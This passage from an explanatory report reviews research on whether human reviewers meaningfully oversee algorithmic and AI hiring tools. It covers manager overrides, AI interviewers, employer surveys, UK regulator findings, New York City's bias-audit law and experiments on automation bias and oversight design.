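*G*, *Y* and *R* are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants; *h* marks those hired and *n* those not hired. Suppose that five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one green and one yellow has chosen the yellow applicant over four greens, which counts as four exceptions. The most possible is 16, from hiring both reds, so the exception rate is 4/16, or 25%. The average in the 15 firms was 22%.

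Managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, more exceptions should have meant better hires. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) higher went with stays about 6% shorter. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its hires about 15% longer than one whose managers often did (the 90th percentile).

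The test also helped less at locations where managers overruled it more often. It lengthened job tenure by about 25% at locations where managers overruled it at an average rate, but by only about 9% where that rate was one standard deviation higher.

Managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, for about a quarter of all hires, and exceptions did not seem to raise it, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small benefit.

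The firms did not assign exception rates at random, and the data do not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. To reduce this problem, Hoffman and colleagues looked separately at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the result held. Some managers may still have had weaker green applicants than other managers, in ways the colours don't capture.

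These findings show that a high override rate is not necessarily a sign of good review. An employer who judged reviewers by that rate would have rated highest the managers whose hires left soonest. Hoffman and colleagues think that many of those managers' overrides came from bias or mistakes, such as overconfidence in their interview impressions. Similarly, Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the good AI would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation.

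The study doesn't show that employers should forbid exceptions, because it compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, not with a firm that allowed none. Some managers may have known things that the test missed, and managers' judgment might also be more useful in skilled jobs. The managers in these firms generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

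The Danish recruiters' choices look better partly because Kaya and Bogers measured a different outcome from Hoffman and colleagues. Jobindex's records show whether recruiters made a list more balanced between men and women, but not whether the people on it did well in the job. Hoffman and colleagues measured how long people stayed in the job and did not measure whether the test or the exceptions treated groups fairly.

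### AI interviewers and human decisions

An employer can also have AI interview applicants and leave the assessment to recruiters. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied an AI voice agent used this way for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment company PSG Global Solutions randomly assigned 40,103 applications to the AI and 13,557 to a human interviewer, and let another 13,396 applicants choose. The AI and the human interviewers followed the same guide but could adapt their follow-up questions. A recruiter then reviewed the recording, the transcript and the results of a language and reasoning test, and decided whether to offer the applicant a job.

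| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Average number of topics covered | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Recruiters' average interview score (1 to 3) | 2.01 | 1.90 |
| Average language test score (1 to 6) | 3.15 | 3.24 |

Applicants assigned to be interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later. Recruiters don't seem to have lowered their standards, since among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed after a month. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired were no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

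The AI's interviews probably gave recruiters more information, since half of these interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of those conducted by humans. Recruiters rated the AI's interviews more highly, but when deciding on an offer they gave those ratings less weight and the language test more. One would not expect this from people who were deferring to a machine. They may have distrusted the AI, since 61% of recruiters in a company survey expected its interviews to be of lower quality.

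But the difference may have little to do with AI. In the human condition, recruiters assessed only interviews they had conducted themselves, while in the AI condition they assessed interviews they had taken no part in. They might have relied just as heavily on the test if a colleague had done the interview, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

Recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview, with its extra information, as one of their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. An employer that wanted the AI only to save labour might be tempted to cut that time, for example by giving recruiters a summary and a suggested score. Recruiters would then be in the same position as the manager with the coloured dashboard.

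Even if it gives no score, an AI interviewer affects what the recruiter can find out. If it never asks about a gap in someone's employment, the recruiter has no answer to read. Technical problems occurred in 7% of the AI's interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. PSG also used software to calculate an "engagement score" for remote applicants from how much detail they gave in their initial form. The software screened out those who scored too low before anyone interviewed them, so recruiters could not correct these decisions when they reviewed interviews.

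The experiment shows that an employer can automate a large part of hiring and still give the reviewer the original evidence. No group of recruiters received the same interviews with an AI recommendation attached, so the experiment can't establish whether leaving out the recommendation improved recruiters' decisions.

### Applicants without an outcome

Random assignment let Jabarian and Henkel compare the two kinds of interviewer, but they could not find out how many suitable people the recruiters turned down. About nine in ten applicants in both groups received no offer, and nobody knows how long those people would have stayed if hired.

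Hoffman and colleagues found a partial way around this problem. Some applicants whom a manager passed over got a job at the same firm in a later month, so the researchers could compare them with the people hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results were clearer for reds hired as exceptions, with passed-over greens staying about 14% longer than those reds and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

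This is better evidence against the exceptions than a comparison of averages, because the applicants were available to the same manager in the same month. But it covers only the passed-over applicants whom the firm eventually hired. They may have been the best of those passed over, which would make the manager's first choice look worse than it was.

Public employment services are better placed to check whether predictions were right. The AMS can find out whether someone in group C later got a job, because the person stays in its records whatever the software predicted. It reported that about 80% to 85% of its predictions had come true. It could use such figures to check whether advisers who rarely changed a classification were sensibly relying on a good tool or missing its mistakes.

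The classification can affect the outcome, though. If people in group C receive less training and then fail to find work, the prediction will count as correct even if the training would have got them a job. Allhutter and colleagues warn of this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. Similarly, if an adviser moves someone from C to B and the help they receive there leads to a job, the software can look wrong.

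Dismissals leave even less to check. When a platform blocks a driver's account, it stops collecting data on that driver's work. If the flag that led to the block was a mistake, there are no later trips to compare it with, so the driver has to provide the evidence in an appeal or in court.

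## How employers say they review, and what inspections found

Few employers let researchers see their hiring records, so many claims about how common human review is rely on employers' own accounts. One claim is that 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools don't reject applicants without human review. Kyra Wilson cited it when the University of Washington announced her team's experiment on biased recommendations, and concluded that people and AI working together was the dominant model. The figure seems to come from a survey that suggests the opposite.

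### Where the 80% comes from

Wilson did not name the survey. But in their paper, Wilson and colleagues cite the careers website Resume Builder for the figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. The remaining 79% would round to 80%.

Resume Builder's *7 in 10 Companies Will Use AI in the Hiring Process*, which presents the results, divides companies into three groups:

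- 21% let AI reject candidates at every stage of hiring without human review.
- 50% let it do so only when screening résumés.
- 29% kept human oversight of every rejection.

The 80% figure therefore counts the middle group as companies that reject nobody without review, although about 71% of companies let AI reject applicants on its own at some stage. Résumé screening is also the task the Washington experiment simulated. The experiment is relevant to these companies because their recruiters may still see the AI's opinion of the applicants who get through, but it doesn't apply to applicants whom AI rejected without review.

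The corrected figure isn't very reliable either. Resume Builder surveyed 948 business leaders online through the polling platform Pollfish in October 2024. They had to be managers over 25 with a degree, a household income of at least $75,000 and a job at a company with more than 21 employees. They also answered a screening question about how much they knew about hiring there. Each answered for a whole company, and there is no reason to think the companies were typical. The three percentages also seem to cover only the 51% whose companies already used AI in hiring, which would be about 480 people.

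Resume Builder's article is also loosely worded. It does not quote the survey question, and it uses "human review" to describe the first group but "human oversight" to describe the third. A manager who sets the cut-off score and checks the weekly totals could honestly say she oversees every rejection without having reviewed any of them. So even 29% may overestimate the share of companies that substantively review every rejection.

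### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys have asked similar questions. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports a survey of nearly 1,400 full-time workers. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* presents a 2026 survey, and CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* describes one by the résumé company Resume Genius. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking platform. In 2022, SHRM asked American HR professionals about automatic filtering.

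| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by HR Dive | Rejecting candidates on AI recommendations, at least in the initial stages | 74% |
| Resume Builder | Letting AI reject candidates without human review, at least at résumé screening | 71% |
| MyPerfectResume | AI automatically rejects candidates before any human review | 65% |
| SHRM | Tools automatically filter out unqualified applicants | 64% |
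| Zinc, cited by the ICO | Automating rejections entirely | 37% |
| Resume Genius, reported by CPA Practice Advisor | AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review | 6% |

Differences in the questions probably explain much of the range, because employers can hardly differ this much between surveys. Resume Genius offered a separate answer for software that screens people out using rules set by humans, and 19% chose it. An employer whose software rejects everyone without a driving licence could choose that answer, but would count as rejecting people automatically in MyPerfectResume's survey. The ICO would not call the same rejection a decision, because a "kill question" like this one applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the candidate.

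The surveys' percentages are also based on different groups. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, 27% of MyPerfectResume's respondents did not use AI in hiring decisions, and another 5% said that AI rejected nobody. Those figures and the 65% add up to 97%, so the 65% seems to be a share of all respondents. Among those who used AI, it would be about 89%.

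Several of these surveys come from résumé-writing companies, which benefit if job seekers worry about software. Employers benefit from playing down the software's role when a regulator or an applicant asks. None of this establishes the true figure, but the surveys give little support to the idea that a person usually reviews each rejection.

### What the UK regulator found

For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO had employers explain their hiring processes, and it read some of their privacy notices and risk assessments. Most employers thought their tools supported decisions rather than made them. They generally required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and pick the candidates for the next stage by hand. But the ICO concluded that the tools were making the decisions in practice.

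The ICO does not say exactly how many employers wrongly believed that a person was making the decisions, and its summaries vary in strength. In one, it says that "many" employers are likely to be relying on solely automated decisions. In another, it says that "some" may have misjudged what their tools do. Its firmest figure is that 16 of the more than 30 employers it talked to were likely to be making solely automated decisions, but it does not say how many of those 16 had believed that a person was deciding.

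The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Some candidates were rejected without anyone intervening. When there were many applications, employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers from relying too heavily on the scores. The ICO attributes this to a conflict between efficiency and review, which it noticed most when employers were rejecting people. If an employer buys software to avoid reading thousands of applications, it loses much of the benefit by having a manager read them.

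Because these employers did not think they were making automated decisions, they had not put the required safeguards in place or told candidates clearly what the software did. Many still had ordinary procedures that let candidates contest a hiring decision and have a person review it. A rejected applicant could therefore have obtained a review, but might not have known there was an automated decision to contest.

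In 2024 the ICO audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, and made almost 300 recommendations. It noted that employers could use suitability scores to make decisions, although many providers had not designed or marketed the tools for that. Its later conversations with employers suggest that employers are doing this.

The ICO sent its findings and recommendations to the employers that were probably making automated decisions, and set a date for improvements. Its *Next steps* reports that 16 employers had confirmed they would act, while its press release, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), gives 16 as the number the ICO wrote to. These confirmations don't show that reviews improved, and the employers could comply by providing the safeguards for automated decisions, without reviewing more rejections before issuing them.

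All of this evidence came from employers that agreed to talk. The ICO had picked employers that were likely to use these tools, which may overstate the problem. But employers that volunteer to explain their hiring to a regulator are probably more confident about it than those that decline.

### Recruiters who feel in control

The employers in the ICO's findings were mostly wrong about what happened to low-ranked candidates. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) examined whether recruiters make a less obvious mistake, underestimating how much AI has shaped the final choices they make themselves. Between September and December 2025, they interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States for about an hour each. The participants ranged from early-career recruiters to directors with more than 20 years' experience, and all had used generative AI in hiring.

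Nearly all of them felt they controlled their hiring decisions. One recruiter called herself "the deciding factor", and a director of recruitment said, "we don't use AI to make any, like, real decisions in hiring". They tended to describe the AI's work as low-level, such as filtering, taking notes or offering a helpful tip.

Some of them then described practices that are hard to reconcile with this. A recruiter who used an AI tool for initial screening said that she didn't have to double-check the candidates it filtered out, because she trusted it. Another used an AI agent that approved about 15% of candidates, and said that she could "almost blindly" move them on to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the bot did only what she told it. But giving the software instructions is like designing the tool, which the ICO does not count as involvement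 in a particular decision. Giving instructions also doesn't show whether the bot applied them correctly to the other 85%.

Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring. Participants used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise what candidates said. One recruiter put AI summaries of his interviews in the file for the hiring manager, and said people very rarely went back to the transcript. A manager who reads the file carefully but doesn't check the transcript will not notice if the summary leaves out the candidate's best answer.

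The director who said that AI made no real decisions also gave the clearest example of an error. His team used an AI-written rubric without checking it properly. The seventh item should not have been there, and the rubric led to inappropriate rankings. The team noticed only when they wondered whether they should have asked candidates about that item. No AI had recommended or rejected anyone, so a search for overridden recommendations would not have found this mistake.

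The argument is strongest where recruiters said they were in control but described practices that contradict this, such as using a screening tool that nobody double-checked. It is weaker where AI only drafted something that a recruiter could edit, because recruiters have always worked from templates and colleagues' notes, which also influence decisions. Surati and colleagues did not compare their participants with recruiters who worked without AI, and they relied on what participants remembered and were willing to share. Three participants withheld details because of company policy. The interviews show that some recruiters misjudge how much they rely on AI, but not how many do or how often it changes who gets the job.

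Recruiters also had limited control over whether to use AI. Some worked for companies that had made using it a goal, and others turned to it because applicants were using AI to send more and better-polished applications. Several then distrusted any résumé that matched the job too well and went back to "gut instinct" or "vibe checks". This judgment is independent of the AI, but it may not correct errors. One participant, for example, treated bold type in a résumé as a warning sign, which could lead a recruiter to reject a strong applicant unfairly.

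Some participants also worried about losing the skills they would need to check the AI's work. One read out AI-written screening questions about technologies she did not understand well, and said she would know much more with training. A recruiter in that position may not recognise a wrong answer, however much time and authority she has.

### New York City's incentive to say that a person decides

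Recruiters may sincerely overestimate their control, but the law can also reward employers for emphasising it. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring and promotion tools for race and sex bias every year. They must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making, which the city's rules say can happen in three ways:

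1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
2. The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgment.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in a decision, and an interview and work experience 30% each. The law covers the tool because the score has the most weight. If the employer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the law no longer covers it, although the software and the applicants are the same. The change could be a real improvement, but an interviewer who has seen the score may let it affect the interview rating, so the score can count for more than its official 30%. People are poor judges of this influence. In the Washington experiment, participants who called the AI's advice unimportant still changed their choices.

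Publishing an audit can also be risky. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but one below 0.8 can attract attention under federal discrimination law. *Null Compliance*, a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case could cost much more.

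For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They covered 391 employers in October and November 2023. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice, including 11 that had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may have sent notices only to applicants, and others may have decided that the law did not cover them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have published one. They wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them. One of the others had stopped using its tools for New York jobs. Some employers also stated publicly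 that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that counts more than any other factor.

In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below the 0.8 threshold. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This is consistent with employers publishing mainly favourable results, but the researchers could not rule out other explanations.

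Even full compliance would reveal little about human review, because the audits compare how a tool scores or selects different groups and don't examine whether recruiters catch its mistakes or add biases of their own. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking of job seekers, however the employer says it uses the output. Employers could then no longer avoid the audit requirement by saying that a person decides, but the audits would still examine only the software.

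The city has done little to test employers' claims. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025 and called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

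Those 17 are not proven violations, and they concern employers that had published something. The Comptroller's figures, as DLA Piper describes them, therefore don't show how many employers wrongly decided that the law did not apply to them. In response, the department agreed to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. These steps, unlike a check of an employer's website, could show whether a score counts for as little as the employer says.

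### What employers are in a position to know

Employers can describe their policies, such as whether managers must look at every candidate and who may overrule a score. They can also report how many applications they receive and how many people review them, which is sometimes enough to rule out a substantive review. In the ICO's example of a company with 10,000 applications, five minutes on each would take 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work for one person. Two recruiters with two weeks would have less than a minute per application. But a lighter workload would not show that reviewers catch mistakes, because people with plenty of time can also defer to the score.

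Employers' beliefs about the results are less useful. CPA Practice Advisor reports that 47% of employers in MyPerfectResume's survey thought AI might have made them miss candidates. They may well be right, but they were guessing unless somebody read the rejected applications. Employers also told the ICO that filtering for the "right" candidates had improved retention. But retention figures leave out everyone the software turned away, and the ICO could not check this claim because it did not study outcomes.

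A survey could ask employers more specifically how many of last month's low-ranked applications a person opened before rejecting them, and how many of those that person moved up. Many employers could look this up in their software's logs. If nobody opened any, those applicants received no substantive review. Even if someone opened them all, the employer would still need a second, independent reading of a sample to find out how many mistakes got through.

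## Experiments on making review more effective

Employers can change what reviewers see, when they see it, and what happens if they make a mistake. Researchers have tested changes of each kind, though mostly on tasks that have little to do with hiring. Several affect how often people follow the software, but few help people tell when it is wrong.

### Explaining the output

An explanation should let a reviewer check the software's reasoning. If the software rejects an applicant for lacking a qualification that appears on page two of her CV, a reviewer who knows the reason can spot the mistake.

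Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations of an AI's answers on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people worked under each condition. On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words supporting the answer highlighted were right 88% of the time.

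On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations made people slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong. Highlighted words are evidence for the AI's answer, so they may distract a reader from text that contradicts it. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

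*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people use an explanation only if it saves them work. Participants had to find the right exit from a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One type of explanation highlighted the AI's path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In an experiment with 340 people, highlighting the path made them less likely to accept wrong answers in the largest mazes, but not in the smaller ones, which they could more easily solve themselves. Written directions ("left, left, up") were no better than no explanation.

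In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But that display practically marks the error for the reviewer, and hiring software that could detect its own mistakes so reliably could correct them itself.

The most relevant test for employers is *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024). In five experiments, 1,403 students and HR employees judged whether 16 applicants met the criteria for a job as head of quality management at a car company. The researchers wrote the CVs so that half of the applicants met the criteria. About three-quarters of the AI's recommendations were right, and the wrong ones were randomly assigned to CVs.

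In three of the experiments, some participants also saw explanations. These were either heatmaps, which shaded the words that most influenced the AI's output, or bars showing how fully the applicant met each criterion. The bars could make a mistake obvious, for example when the AI rejected someone whose bars were all green.

| Participants | Correct without advice | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice |
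|---|---|---|---|
| HR employees, no explanations | 68% | 71% | 56% |
| Students, heatmaps for some, 60 seconds per CV | 71% | 78% | 61% |
| Students, heatmaps for some, no time limit | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Students, bars for some | 72% | 77% | 63% |

Neither the heatmaps nor the bars significantly improved decisions after wrong advice. The regression results imply that the bars raised people's confidence by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong, and hardly affected it when the advice was right. An employer who asked recruiters whether such bars were useful might therefore get a misleadingly positive answer.

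The last column of the table is also the catch rate, since anyone who decided correctly after wrong advice must have rejected it. The HR employees caught 56% of the wrong recommendations but also overrode 29% of the right ones. Overall, they did no better than colleagues who received no advice. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 75% of the time.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people review the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The time saved could still be useful in hiring if reviewers spent it opening more of the rejected applications.

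### Making reviewers think first

Another approach is to delay the software's answer or have reviewers make their own judgment before they see it. These measures, called cognitive forcing functions, come from fields such as medicine and aviation. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they include checklists and requiring a doctor to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. They should help if people defer to the software to save effort or because its answer anchors their judgment.

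Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, make a first decision without them, or wait 30 seconds. Results for these three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

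| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With forced reflection, people caught 27% of the AI's wrong advice, up from 8%. But people without AI got 49% of the same meals right, so forced reflection recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

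Forced reflection also did little for overall accuracy. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so catching 19 percentage points more of its mistakes should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. Accuracy rose by only about one point, which was not statistically significant. This implies that people did roughly five points worse when the AI was right, perhaps because some never clicked to see its suggestion. If so, forced reflection made people more independent of the AI without making them much better at judging when to follow it. With more accurate software, it could lower overall accuracy.

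Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the plain explanation. Those who liked or trusted their system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an employer should not choose a design by asking reviewers which they prefer. Delays also add up, since waiting 30 seconds for each of 10,000 applications would take 83 hours.

None of the hiring experiments described earlier made recruiters rate an applicant before seeing the software's rating. An employer could try this by hiding the software's rating until the recruiter has entered their own. But it would help only the applicants whose files the recruiter opens.

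### Holding reviewers accountable

If reviewers defer because they feel someone else is responsible, making them answer for their decisions should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with their flight simulation in a study published in 2000. Students they held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

Employers can't easily copy this, because the experimenters knew which decisions were right, whereas a recruiter's boss often knows only how quickly the recruiter filled the post. In the hiring example of Gaube and colleagues, the manager who checks the AI's scores reports to a group leader and is responsible for finishing the task quickly. Holding reviewers accountable for speed could well make them defer to the AI more.

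Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that reviewers who must file a report after every override may leave a wrong output alone if they lack a good explanation for changing it. Austria's employment advisers faced a similar burden when they disagreed with the software. An employer could avoid this problem by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer changed the output.

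Holding reviewers accountable probably achieves little if they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome than those who had one. This result is about how responsible people feel and doesn't show whether having a choice helps them catch more errors.

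### Warnings, training and more time

The easiest remedy, telling reviewers that the software makes mistakes, does not reliably prevent automation bias. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites research showing that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check. Students in Skitka's simulator also deferred to an aid they knew sometimes failed. Although a general warning gives reviewers a reason to check, it doesn't help them find which outputs are wrong.

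Training that shows people examples of the software's errors is more promising. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that it can help people recognise such errors later. It should work best for errors that follow a pattern. Dell'Acqua's recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the participants of Cecil and colleagues practised on two, but neither experiment had an untrained group for comparison, so neither shows whether the practice helped. The Washington participants made less stereotypical choices when they took an implicit association test first, but they weren't clearly more sceptical of the AI.

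More time didn't help much either. In experiments by Cecil and colleagues, students who had 60 seconds per CV caught 61% of the wrong recommendations, and those with no time limit caught 62%. The comparison is rough because these were separate experiments, and even 60 seconds is more than many recruiters have.

### Showing how sure the software is

If software is wrong more often when its confidence is low, showing that confidence could direct reviewers to the cases that need attention. People in the beer experiment did better with the AI's answer and confidence than either they or the AI did alone. But everyone who had the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the experiment can't show how much seeing it helped. Buçinca and colleagues made a more direct comparison by showing some participants the AI's confidence whenever it was low. These participants' results did not differ significantly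 from those of people who saw only the explanation.

The confidence figure also has to be accurate. Well-calibrated software is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Bansal and colleagues had to adjust their model's poorly calibrated figures before using them. Recruiters may also confuse confidence with suitability. An applicant can get a fit score of 62 because the software rates her as average with high confidence.

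Sterz and colleagues describe a more ambitious approach, called conformal prediction, in which software proposes a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum probability of including the right one. The system accepts the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. This has improved accuracy on some tasks. In a hiring screen, a person would decide only the cases in which the set included both "invite" and "reject", so nobody would review cases in which the software proposed only one answer and it was wrong. The guarantee also depends on having past cases with known right answers, which few employers have.

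### Four conditions for effective oversight

A remedy can improve one part of a review and still fail because something else is missing. Sterz and colleagues argue that the person overseeing a system is effective if, and only if, they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** They can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A recruiter whose overrides the company ignores has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.
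- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about the situation, including the risks and what they could do about them. A recruiter who sees a score but not the application lacks this.
- **Self-control.** They can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion, or work so dull that nobody could stay attentive, can take this away.
- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risks while giving suitable weight to other interests. A racist reviewer who deliberately overrides high scores for people of colour may meet the other three conditions but not this one.

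They argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible. An employer that gives a reviewer too little power, knowledge or control therefore cannot fairly blame the reviewer for missing a mistake.

Competence consists largely of knowing what to do and being able to do it, so it is not a separate condition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the conditions to the design of jobs and screens and suggests that more satisfying work may encourage fitting intentions.

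The conditions help explain why the remedies have limited effects. An explanation may improve a reviewer's epistemic access but can't make the reviewer want to use the information, while accountability may motivate a reviewer who still lacks the information to find a mistake. In hiring, the reviewer's role can itself involve conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must both invite the best candidates and prevent unfairness, when the only way to correct unfairness may be to invite people who appear less suitable.

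The four conditions are a definition, though, not an experimental result. Terms such as "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions are deliberately vague so that they can apply in different settings. An employer can use the list to find out why a review is likely to fail, but not to predict how many errors it will catch.

### Applying the framework to automated interviews

Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to a hypothetical system that scores recorded video interviews. One part of the system transcribes the answers. Another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit from 0% to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower the score. Three people share the oversight:

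| Role | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Audio quality, accents and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Accuracy and fairness figures for many applicants | Warn the other two or stop the scoring |
| Compliance officer | Whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment | Stop the scoring and suggest fixes |

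Suppose an applicant has a bad microphone and scores 41%. If a warning appears, the manager can watch the recording and assess her separately. If the manager misses the problem, the technician may later notice that non-native speakers are getting lower scores and stop the system. This would protect later applicants, but it would help the first applicant only if someone went back to her case, which the example doesn't include.

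The framework is useful because it requires the employer to specify who is responsible for noticing each problem. When the researchers filled it in for hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They also note that the manager could miss errors because they have many applicants to review and little time.

The example has other weaknesses. The manager's warning tool monitors the word error rate, which is the share of words the software gets wrong. The tool can only estimate this rate for a new applicant, because calculating it requires a correct transcript. The example also doesn't hide the 41% score from the manager, who may find it hard to assess the applicant independently after seeing it. Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on four kinds of work to see whether it was practical, but they did not test whether using it reduces errors.

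### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that better design can solve the problem. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for meaningful human involvement. He argues that all these policies share two flaws.

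The first is that people can't do what the policies ask. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. That can be harder than making the original decision. Green cites evidence that people follow bad advice, override good advice and bring their own biases to the decision. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were.

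The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that policymakers may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected because they believe a person will catch its errors. The people who chose the system can also blame the reviewer when the system fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he said the system was wrong 96% of the time. An employer could similarly buy software because it supposedly outperforms recruiters and then blame a recruiter for not correcting it.

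Green wants institutions to show that human oversight works before they use a system; he does not propose removing the human. They would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision, since some uses are unacceptable even with perfect oversight. They would then test how people work with the algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. If the tests showed that it improved decisions and that staff could oversee it, the public or an elected body would still have to approve it. The institution would keep monitoring it afterwards.

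One reply to Green is that the evidence is less one-sided than he suggests. Sterz and colleagues describe it as mixed and cite cases in which people caught automated errors. Green himself cites a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. All four studies that found no automation bias, and three that found only a weaker form, tested experts on realistic tasks.

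This is a good reason not to apply error rates from online experiments directly to recruiters, but it doesn't show that recruiters are immune to wrong advice. In Cecil and colleagues' study, wrong advice misled HR employees about as often as it misled students. It also misled many of the French recruiters.

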